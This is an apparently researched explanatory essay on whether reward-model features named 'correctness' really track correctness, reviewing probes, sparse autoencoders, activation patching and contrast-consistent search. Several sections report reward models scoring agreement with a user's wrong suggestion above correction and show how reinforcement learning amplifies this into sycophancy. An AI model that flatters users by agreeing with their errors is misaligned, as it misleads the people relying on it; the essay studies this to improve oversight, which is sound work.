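| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An invitation to ask more questions |
| 57250 | Numerical calculations | +3.5 | A calculation of heat ending in 2,496 joules |
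| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A joke about national stereotypes in a bar |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The same sentence about reusable code is an example for two features with different names, and a polite closing line is an example of ethics. When a feature is named from only a few passages, several names would fit.

Zhang and colleagues say that features with positive weights often reflect desirable qualities, including factual accuracy, and give "calculations and programming" as an example. But GPT-4o's description of that feature mentions technical and analytical text, not whether the text is accurate.

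Two of the passages shown for the "numerical calculations" feature appear to answer the same question, about the heat needed to warm some water by 12 degrees. One ends with 2,496 joules and the other with 2,508. If the question concerned 50 grams of water, the correct answer is 50 × 4.18 × 12 = 2,508, so the first passage contains a multiplication error. The feature activates on both passages and raises both scores. If it activates equally on both, it gives the right answer no advantage. The passages are shown without activation strengths, so the feature may respond more to the right one, but nothing published about it supports a name beyond "calculation".

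### A probe for correctness

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use their benchmark, MRMBench, to test whether a reward model's activations contain information about an answer's correctness, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property, they leave the reward model unchanged and train a linear classifier on its final-layer activations at the end of the answer.

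The correctness labels come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human annotators rated answers from 0 to 4. In the simpler version of the test, ratings of 3 and 4 count as correct and lower ratings as incorrect. The benchmark has one label per answer, so it doesn't show any disagreement among annotators, and a probe scores the same for matching a disputed rating as for matching an obvious one.

Across the eleven reward models in the main comparison, the probes predicted this label with 64.7 to 74.5 percent accuracy. This is a modest result, because about 60 percent of the training answers are labeled "correct", so a probe that ignored the activations and always predicted "correct" could score about 60 percent on a test set with the same mix.

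The mix in the test set may be more uneven. The two highest-scoring reward models use different base models, with seven billion and two billion parameters, but both score 74.5 percent on correctness. This would happen if 74.5 percent of the test answers were labeled correct and both probes classified every answer as correct. In that case, none of the eleven would beat a constant guess. Scores on a harder version of the test, with three levels of correctness, add to the suspicion. The same two models score 28.2 and 27.2 percent, below the one third expected from random guessing, and the best of the eleven scores 51.5 percent.

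Huo and colleagues also trained language models with ten of their own reward models. Reward models with higher probe scores produced better language models, with correlations above 0.8 for every property. For correctness, however, GPT-4 decided which answers were better. Human annotators later repeated the check for coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not for correctness.

The rating scale also mixes correctness with completeness. An answer must include all necessary details to get a 4, and a mostly accurate answer that leaves out a little information gets a 3. A probe could therefore predict many of the ratings from how complete an answer looks.

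### When completeness looks like good reasoning

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how easily this can happen, although they studied a language model rather than a reward model. They collected solutions to reasoning problems that already had numerical rewards from reinforcement learning. They labelled 1,000 high-reward solutions "good reasoning" and 1,000 low-reward solutions "bad reasoning", then trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed them.

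They measured how well the features separated the two groups with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. When they kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and compressed these into a two-dimensional map, the score rose to 0.79. Without further checks, a researcher might have concluded from this that the features represented good reasoning.

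Nagilla and colleagues instead checked what else could separate the groups. The good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones. A final answer in a box appeared in 99 percent of the good solutions and 69 percent of the bad ones, and the reasoning section was properly closed in 100 and 83 percent. They then trained classifiers that used the text and no activations:

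| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer-formatting words | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Nagilla and colleagues also tried an autoencoder that someone else had trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed the threshold for distinguishing the groups, and its 50 best features gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. They conclude that the 0.79 came from fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 solutions, and that most of the separation reflected whether a solution was complete.

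The first conclusion is well supported, although the researchers did not train an autoencoder by the same method on unfiltered solutions, which would show what selecting by reward added. The second is less certain. The AUROC for the three signs of completeness is 0.70 with a margin of 0.20 either way, so the true value could be anywhere from chance (0.50) to very good (0.90). The classifier without formatting words did almost as well as the full one, which suggests that differences in vocabulary matter too. A program that only counts words could tell the groups apart, so a feature's ability to separate them is not evidence that it tracks sound reasoning.

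### When the user suggests an answer

Agreement with the user is a more serious rival to correctness than length or formatting, because graders may approve of an answer for agreeing with them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this bias: three from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

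The researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and academic subjects. They first gave each reward model the questions without any hint and kept only those where it gave the right option the highest score. Then they added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and counted how often the model favoured the suggestion.

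| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |

The difference would be 100 points for a score that tracked only correctness and zero for one that tracked only agreement. The four newer models fall in between, so their scores depend on both. DeBERTa's choices hardly depend on whether the suggestion is right. Even when the user suggested the right answer and DeBERTa had chosen it without a hint, DeBERTa rejected it 40 percent of the time. Some of its agreement with wrong suggestions therefore probably comes from instability rather than a preference for agreeing.

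Fein and colleagues kept only the questions where a model ranked the right answer first on its own, so ignorance can't explain why it then agreed with a user's wrong opinion. Adding one sentence about that opinion changed the ranking in a quarter to nearly two thirds of cases.

### How agreement comes to earn a higher score

A simple model of the grader shows where this behaviour could come from. Suppose a grader gives an answer 1.5 points for agreeing with the user and 1 point for being correct, then chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. When the user is wrong, the agreeing answer gets 1.5 points and the correction gets 1, so the grader picks the agreeing answer with probability σ(0.5), or 62 percent of the time.

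The training loss is smallest when the reward model's scores differ by the same amount as the grader's values. A perfectly trained reward model therefore scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. More data from the same graders would only make this estimate more precise.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges the effect. In a common idealization, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(t·r) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and t is the strength of the training. If a share q of the language model's answers agree with the user at the start, that share initially changes at the rate

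dq/dt = q(1 − q) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of corrections)

Shapira and colleagues compared these two averages in real reward models and derived this kind of condition for when training increases sycophancy. In the example, if half of the answers agree with a mistaken user at the start and the score difference is 0.5, the share that agree rises to 62 percent at t = 1 and 88 percent at t = 4. The graders preferred the agreeing answer only 62 percent of the time, so at t = 4 the language model gives it much more often than they preferred it.

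Agreement with the user can earn a higher score even if the graders aren't biased toward it. Suppose the graders always choose the correct answer, and the user is right on 60 percent of the questions where the reward model can't identify that answer. The agreeing answer then wins 60 percent of those comparisons, and the reward model predicts the verdicts best by scoring it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The preference for agreement is hard to remove because agreement is useful evidence of correctness in these cases.

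### Trying to remove agreement

If a network represented agreement along a direction of its own, researchers could delete that direction and see whether the remaining score tracked correctness better. Fein and colleagues tried this for several properties. They found each direction with a difference-of-means probe and scaled it to length 1, which gives a vector p. Then they subtracted the part of the final activations h that lies along it:

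h_null = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. Multiplying by p turns that number back into a vector, and α sets how much of that vector to subtract. With α = 1, nothing along p remains, so activations of (3, 4) become (0, 4) when p is (1, 0). To remove several directions at once, the researchers first made them perpendicular and then subtracted the part of h along each one.

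The last step of most reward models is a weighted sum, r = w · h, so the effect on the score is easy to calculate:

r_null = r − α(p · h)(w · p)

The score changes only if the answer has the property (p · h is not zero) and the reward model uses that direction (w · p is not zero).

The method worked well for length. For each problem in a set of school mathematics questions, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong solution with a right one, and then with a longer version of the right one. DeBERTa picked the right solution 49.5 percent of the time in its short version and 83.7 percent in its long version. After they removed the length direction, the figures were 45.8 and 46.6 percent. A test using only the long versions would have made DeBERTa seem to recognize correct mathematics, when it was mostly responding to length. AllenAI-Llama-8B instead favored shorter solutions. It picked the right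 solution 81.2 percent of the time in the short version but only 56.2 percent in the long version, and removing the length direction raised the figure for the long version to 75.5 percent.

Hedging gave similar results. Starting a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Removing one direction reduced the loss to less than two points in three of the models and turned it into a slight gain in the other two. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not measurably drop.

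Removing the agreement direction, by contrast, reduced wrong agreement in 17 of the 20 combinations of five reward models and four sets of questions, but it also reduced useful agreement in all 17. Useful agreement means agreeing with a right suggestion on a question that the model had got wrong by itself. Averaged over the 20 combinations, wrong agreement fell from 44 to 38 percent, while useful agreement fell from 51 to 27 percent. The worst case was AllenAI-Llama-8B on school mathematics, where wrong agreement rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent and useful agreement fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

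The imaginary grader from before can show how this might happen. Let the first activation stand for agreement and the second for correctness, with weights of 1.5 and 1:

| Answer | Activations | Original score | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a wrong suggestion | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Corrects a wrong suggestion | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
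| Agrees with a right suggestion | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Contradicts a right suggestion | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the probe finds pure agreement, (1, 0), removing it makes the correct answer win in both situations. If it finds an equal mixture of agreement and correctness, removing it still lets the wrong answer win when the user suggests it, and the right answer no longer wins when the user suggests the right one. A probe could find such a mixture because the network uses overlapping directions for the two properties, or because most of the agreeing examples used to fit the probe were also correct.

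Fein and colleagues favour the explanation that agreement overlaps with useful information inside the network. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the final activations to tell agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61 in four of the models and 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, which also agreed with wrong suggestions least often. The same kind of classifier reached 0.84 to 1.00 for length.

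This result suggests that correctness is hard to read from the last layer, but it may exaggerate the difficulty. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so a feature only has to rank those answers correctly. For example, a feature might have a value of 5 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one on an easy question, and 2 and 1 on a hard one. It ranks the answers correctly within each question, but its AUROC across both questions is 0.75 because the wrong answer to the easy question scores higher than the right answer to the hard one. The classifier was also linear and used only the final layer, so correctness might still be readable earlier in the network or with a more complicated method.

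### Names that people can check on any answer

A reader who can't follow a proposed proof of an unsolved problem can still count its words, search it for links, notice hedging and see whether it reaches a conclusion. If the user said the conjecture was true, the reader can also see whether the proof agrees. The reader can therefore test feature names such as "length", "links", "hedging" and "agreement" even on proofs they can't evaluate, but to test "correctness" they would have to know whether the proof is right.

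Researchers can also test the checkable names by editing responses. To study hedging, Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt without changing the question or the answer. A similar test for correctness would change only the number in an answer, such as 2,508 joules to 2,496, but whoever makes the edit has to know which number is right. Fein and colleagues could measure wrong agreement only because their questions came with answer keys. Reward-model tests that use verified answers also come with keys.

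"Safe" falls between these cases. Most people can recognize an insult or instructions for fraud, so they can check a safety feature on most conversations, but not on a long program with a hidden security flaw, where judging safety takes the same expertise as judging correctness.

Checkable names are still useful for ruling out false candidates for a correctness feature. If a feature stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the answers are the same length, "correctness" is the wrong name for it. A feature that passes tests for length, links, hedging, completeness and agreement is a better candidate, but it might still respond to another quality of convincing answers that nobody thought to test.

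## Features with several meanings and names that fail on new data

A feature's name can be wrong on ordinary text that anyone could judge. This usually happens because a researcher chose the name after looking at one kind of text, and the feature responds to something else in another kind. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and some comes from image models. This evidence is relevant to reward models because developers build them from language models and researchers name features in both by the same methods.

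### One neuron, three apparent meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts a sentence into 768 numbers, each the output of one neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that activated single neurons most strongly to try to find out what each neuron meant. In a collection of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have seemed a good name for the neuron.

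The researchers then gave the same model 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. This time the top sentences for neuron 221 described historical events and began with a date. In a third collection, from online novels, the top sentences described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

People easily see patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran a blind test. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a randomly chosen direction, or random sentences.

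| Set of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, and there is no reason to think BERT uses a random direction for anything. Across four collections (the fourth was a larger sample of Wikipedia), neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

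Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by two facts about BERT's activations. First, each collection covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of the activation space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Similarly, the northernmost villages in Italy are German-speaking and many people in the northernmost villages of Finland speak Sámi, but "north" doesn't mean "German-speaking" or "Sámi-speaking".

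To test the second fact, the researchers measured how much the top sentences' nearest neighbours overlapped, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference supports the explanation, although both scores are low. Some patterns also came from the annotators themselves. One of the six found 1.6 patterns per direction, and another found 0.56.

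Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. Within a single collection, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for about a quarter of word-neuron pairs. For 1.9 percent of pairs it did so in all four collections, far more often than chance would produce. But a researcher who reads top examples from only one collection can't tell which names will hold in the others. If someone named a feature "correctness" after reading solutions to school mathematics, they would need to run the same test on history essays and computer programs.

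### Two properties in one feature

Neurons and directions can also respond to several things because a network has too few dimensions to give every property its own. A vector with 768 entries has space for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more properties than that by letting their directions overlap slightly. This works because most properties are absent from most text, so few of the overlapping directions are in use at once. Because of the overlap, a feature that measures one property also picks up part of another.

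An invented reward model with only two activation entries shows what this could do to the name "correctness". Let correctness lie along (1, 0) and fluency along (0.6, 0.8). An answer with c units of correctness and f units of fluency then has the activations

c(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8) = (c + 0.6f, 0.8f)

A researcher finds a feature whose value is the first entry, c + 0.6f. Suppose the network detects right answers strongly on easy questions (c = 3) but only faintly on hard ones (c = 0.2). Wrong answers have c = 0, fluent answers have f = 2, and clumsy ones have f = 0.

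| Answer | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right and fluent | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Right but clumsy | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong but fluent | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong and clumsy | 0 | 0 |

The top examples are all right answers. In a full test on the easy questions, both right answers also rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC for correctness is 1. On the hard questions, both fluent answers rank above both clumsy ones, so the AUROC is 1 for fluency, but it is 0.75 for correctness because a fluent wrong answer scores 1.2 and a clumsy right one scores 0.2.

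People could discover this fault without judging any hard answers. If they rewrite the clumsy wrong answer to an easy question in fluent prose, the feature rises from 0 to 1.2 although the answer is still wrong. They could correct the fault by subtracting three quarters of the second entry from the first, which leaves exactly c because 0.75 × 0.8f = 0.6f. A sparse autoencoder that learned separate dictionary entries for correctness and fluency would also fix it.

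Overlap between two features causes more trouble when they are often active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interaction between two autoencoder features by multiplying how much their directions overlap, how often they are active together, and how strongly. By this measure, a feature for correctness could overlap with one for medieval recipes and cause little interference, because the two would rarely be active together. Overlap between correctness and fluency would interfere more, because most good answers have both. So would overlap between correctness and agreement with the user, which proved hard to separate in real reward models.

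### When changing a feature misleads

A researcher who distrusts top examples can change part of the network's state and observe the output. One way is activation patching, which copies activations from one input to another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher saves one component's activations, then inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component helps it recall where landmarks are.

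A more precise version copies only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, v:

patched B = B + (v · A − v · B)v

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can work even when the network does not normally use v, if v combines two other directions. The *disconnected* direction differs between the two inputs but can't affect the output. The *dormant* direction can affect the output but has the same value for both inputs.

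Another invented reward model uses its second activation entry as its score. A right answer has activations (1, 0) and a wrong one has (−1, 0). Only the first entry differs, so both score 0 and the score does not depend on correctness. The researcher then patches the wrong answer along v = (0.71, 0.71). The right answer measures 0.71 along v and the wrong one −0.71, a difference of about 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 times v, or (1, 1). This changes the wrong answer's activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and raises its score from 0 to 1.

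The patched answer now scores higher than the right answer used for the patch, yet the researcher could wrongly conclude that they had found the correctness feature behind the score. Copying the whole activation vector instead would leave the score at 0 and reveal the mistake.

The researchers found a case like this in a language model that had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. A direction in one layer seemed to carry the position of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect misleading directions like this to be common. They also found a direction that does carry this information, in the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer. They confirmed this with further experiments on how the model used that direction.

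Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is so broad that even intuitive and desirable explanations meet it. The method for detecting illusions can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues attribute the reported cases to how the directions were trained and evaluated. This leaves open how often the problem arises in practice, but the arithmetic still holds, so a patch that raises a reward model's score is not enough to show that the model normally relies on that direction.

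### Checking autoencoders against chance

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features. It's hard to know whether they succeed, because a real network's true features are unknown. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four autoencoder designs all reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of active entries as the autoencoders in *SAFER* did, recovered 43 percent. All four found mainly the most frequent features, so an autoencoder could easily miss a feature that matters only for rare, difficult answers.

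They then trained autoencoders on a real language model but kept every dictionary direction near its random starting point. Automatically written descriptions of these features predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether new passages would activate them, compared with 90 percent for normal autoencoders.

This is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds. "Near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still allows a learned part to make up 60 percent of a direction's length. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder weights that determine what activates each feature, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of autoencoders themselves.

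In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomized the weights of the language models (Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In the largest model, explanations of the autoencoders' features predicted activations about as well as explanations of features from the trained model. The gap was wider in smaller models.

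A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so a feature can reliably respond to that word. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A high explanation score shows that a name predicts when a feature activates, which can be true even if the feature responds to a single word. If right answers in the test passages often contained "therefore", a feature for that word might get a high score under the name "correct reasoning".

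### Features that depend on the training run

Every autoencoder starts from random weights, which affect the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single feature in the other run. The two runs shared 42 percent of features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others.

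Some of the unshared features had convincing names. One responded to articles and other common words in legal documents, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

In a larger and more reassuring study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75 percent of the other runs. They used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The features that almost never reappeared, many of which responded to fragments of words, were individually unimportant. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features.

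Together, the unstable features in each run covered much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that runs often divide the same region differently. For example, one autoencoder might describe answers with the directions "correct" and "fluent", while another might use "correct and fluent" and "correct but clumsy". Only the first pair contains a feature for correctness alone. If both pairs reconstruct the activations about equally well, which pair an autoencoder learns could depend on the random start.

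Training a sparse autoencoder on more data makes its features more reproducible, but reconstruction error doesn't show how much data is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 percent of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Anyone who finds a correctness feature in one autoencoder should therefore look for it in a second, even if the first has low reconstruction error.

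### Silence on "short" and a response to "coffin"

A feature that reappears in every run may still have gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature of Gemma-2-2B that activates on most words starting with S but not on "short". A second feature, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, activates instead and also carries the information about the first letter. The researchers call this *feature absorption*.

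Absorption happens because autoencoder training rewards sparsity. "Short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder would need two active features to represent the word and its first letter separately. If each has a strength of 1, they add 2 to the sparsity penalty. If their directions are perpendicular, a single feature halfway between them can reproduce the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Leaving the general "starts with S" feature off therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.59. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not solve the problem.

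"Correct" is a general property like "starts with S", and "correct multiplication" is a special case like "short". A correctness feature could therefore fail to activate on right answers to multiplication problems. A feature for mistakes could fail to activate on one common kind of mistake. This is more dangerous, because a developer using it to search for faulty programs would see no activation and assume the programs were correct. Chanin and colleagues could find the gaps because anyone can check a word's first letter. A simple probe also identified first letters better than any of the autoencoder features, so a probe may avoid the problem when researchers know in advance what they're looking for.

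A feature can also have the opposite fault and respond too widely. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, whose features had been named by OpenAI's o4-mini. One coffee feature, in the eighteenth layer, fit its name. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese text, and when they turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

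A feature in the twenty-ninth layer was named "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it normally went on to write about a coffin. With the feature strongly suppressed, it used other words instead, such as "casket". Both the activations and the suppression experiment therefore showed that the name was wrong. A feature for "Morocco" likewise responded to words containing "mor", and one for exposure to hazards also responded to exposure in photography.

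Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their study doesn't show how many automatic names are wrong. But the examples suggest that a wrong name can be easy to correct. "Coffin" is a disagreement case for the names "coffee" and "words with coff" because it fits only the second, and any reader can see that.

### A single meaning with two possible names

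Researchers can reduce all of these faults by using several text datasets, repeating the training, comparing with random networks and changing one property at a time. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested image models with pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped. They checked whether the features matched to that detail switched on or off accordingly. Among the measures they evaluated, only theirs reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The method requires knowing which version of the detail each picture shows.

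Even if such methods eventually produced a reward-model feature with one meaning, no gaps and the same behaviour in every run, the circularity argument would still apply. An approval feature with the same properties would pass the same tests if correctness and approval coincided on every tested answer.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in theory, a couple of examples on which two concepts differ can be enough to separate them. In practice, even a partial correlation causes difficulty. The researchers varied how often concepts such as a scientific topic and a positive tone occurred together in generated sentences, then looked for each concept in two language models. Probes kept their quality up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then got worse. Correctness and approval are probably more strongly correlated than that in most preference data.

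Mueller and colleagues also found that most of their autoencoder features tracked a single concept, but turning one up often changed how the model represented other concepts. Even if an experiment shows that a feature responds only to correct answers, a developer may not be able to use it to raise or lower correctness alone.

When a name fails on a hard answer, it takes some care to identify the cause. Suppose a specialist finds a mistake in a fluent proof that the graders accepted, and the supposed correctness feature has a high value on that proof. A feature that mixes correctness with fluency would give this result, but so would a feature that tracks only the graders' approval, if they accepted the proof because it read well.

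Answers that are easy to judge can be used to distinguish a mixed feature from one that tracks approval. Rewriting an easy wrong answer in fluent prose raises the mixed feature, as in the invented example above, but it should hardly move the approval feature, because graders reject an obviously wrong answer however well it reads. A better dictionary or probe might extract the correctness part of a mixed feature, but if the feature tracks approval, a better dictionary would only give a cleaner measure of approval.

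## Consistency checks as a substitute for human labels

The rewriting test works only if somebody knows that the easy answer is wrong. We can test a feature for logical consistency without that knowledge. If one answer states that a proof is valid and another states that it is invalid, even a reader who can't follow the proof knows that exactly one of them is right. A feature with a high value on both answers therefore isn't tracking correctness.

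Truth follows many logical rules. For example, a claim and its denial can't both be true, and "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. These rules hold for research mathematics as well as for simple facts like the capital of Australia, so they apply even to claims the evaluator can't check. Most features don't have to follow them. Length doesn't, for instance, because an answer and its denial can be equally long. A researcher could therefore search a network for a direction whose values follow the rules of logic and hope that it represents truth. The search would use no human verdicts, which would contradict the circularity argument's premise that every test of "correctness" depends on them.

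### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which they applied to language models, not reward models. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", then ran both versions through the network and recorded its activations at the end of each.

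The two versions differ in their last word, and one is true while the other is false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. They then fit a probe that converts the remaining activations into a probability that the text is true. With p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version, the loss for each question is:

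Loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term requires at least one of the probabilities to be close to 0. Take the question "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", to which the right answer is "No":

| p₊ ("Yes") | p₋ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
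| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions, which covered film reviews, news topics, short stories and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the test material. Across the other five, the CCS probe answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent when the researchers took the answers from the models' output. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. On GPT-J, the base model for Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model, CCS reached 61.7 percent and the output 56.0 percent.

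A second experiment came closer to finding knowledge that a model doesn't express. The researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model's output from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But Burns and colleagues noticed that correct answers had much the same effect on the output, so the absurd ones may have confused the model instead of leading it to state things it "knew" to be false.

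Logical consistency may also have contributed little to the result. The researchers tried a simpler method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" versions vary most. This method reached 70.1 percent, about one point less than CCS. Most of the success seems to have come from comparing two texts that were identical except for the answer.

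### Which end is "true"

The first and last rows of the table have the same loss, although the first probe's answer is right and the last one's is wrong. Swapping p₊ and p₋ on every question reverses all of a probe's answers and leaves the loss unchanged. CCS therefore finds a line through the activations but doesn't identify which end means "true". Burns and colleagues used an answer key to calculate the accuracy both ways round, and reported the higher figure.

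A single reliable human label, such as "Yes" to "Is 2 + 2 = 4?", would show which end of the line means "true" for every other question, provided that the probe got that one right. In principle, the researcher might not need even that label. If two statements lie at opposite ends of the line, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The end where the joined statement falls is the "false" end.

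Neither solution distinguishes correctness from approval, because a sensible grader also accepts 2 + 2 = 4 and rejects a joined statement if they reject half of it. If the line represents approval, these methods only show the researcher which end the graders approve of.

### Any feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth at all. Let h be any property of a question that is either present (1) or absent (0), and consider a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. Its loss is:

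[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0 + 0 = 0

For example, h could be "the question contains a number". The probe would then answer "No" to "Are cats mammals?" and "Yes" to both "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "Is 2 + 2 = 4?". It gets two of the three wrong, yet its loss is zero, the lowest possible. A second theorem shows that, for any probe that is not perfectly consistent and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss.

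Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows that such probes exist, not that the search will find them. CCS uses a weighted sum of activations, which can't itself combine "contains a number" with "ends in Yes" in the required way, so the network would already have to represent that combination. Experiments are needed to determine which feature the search finds, because that depends on what the network represents most prominently.

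### Random words and Alice's opinions

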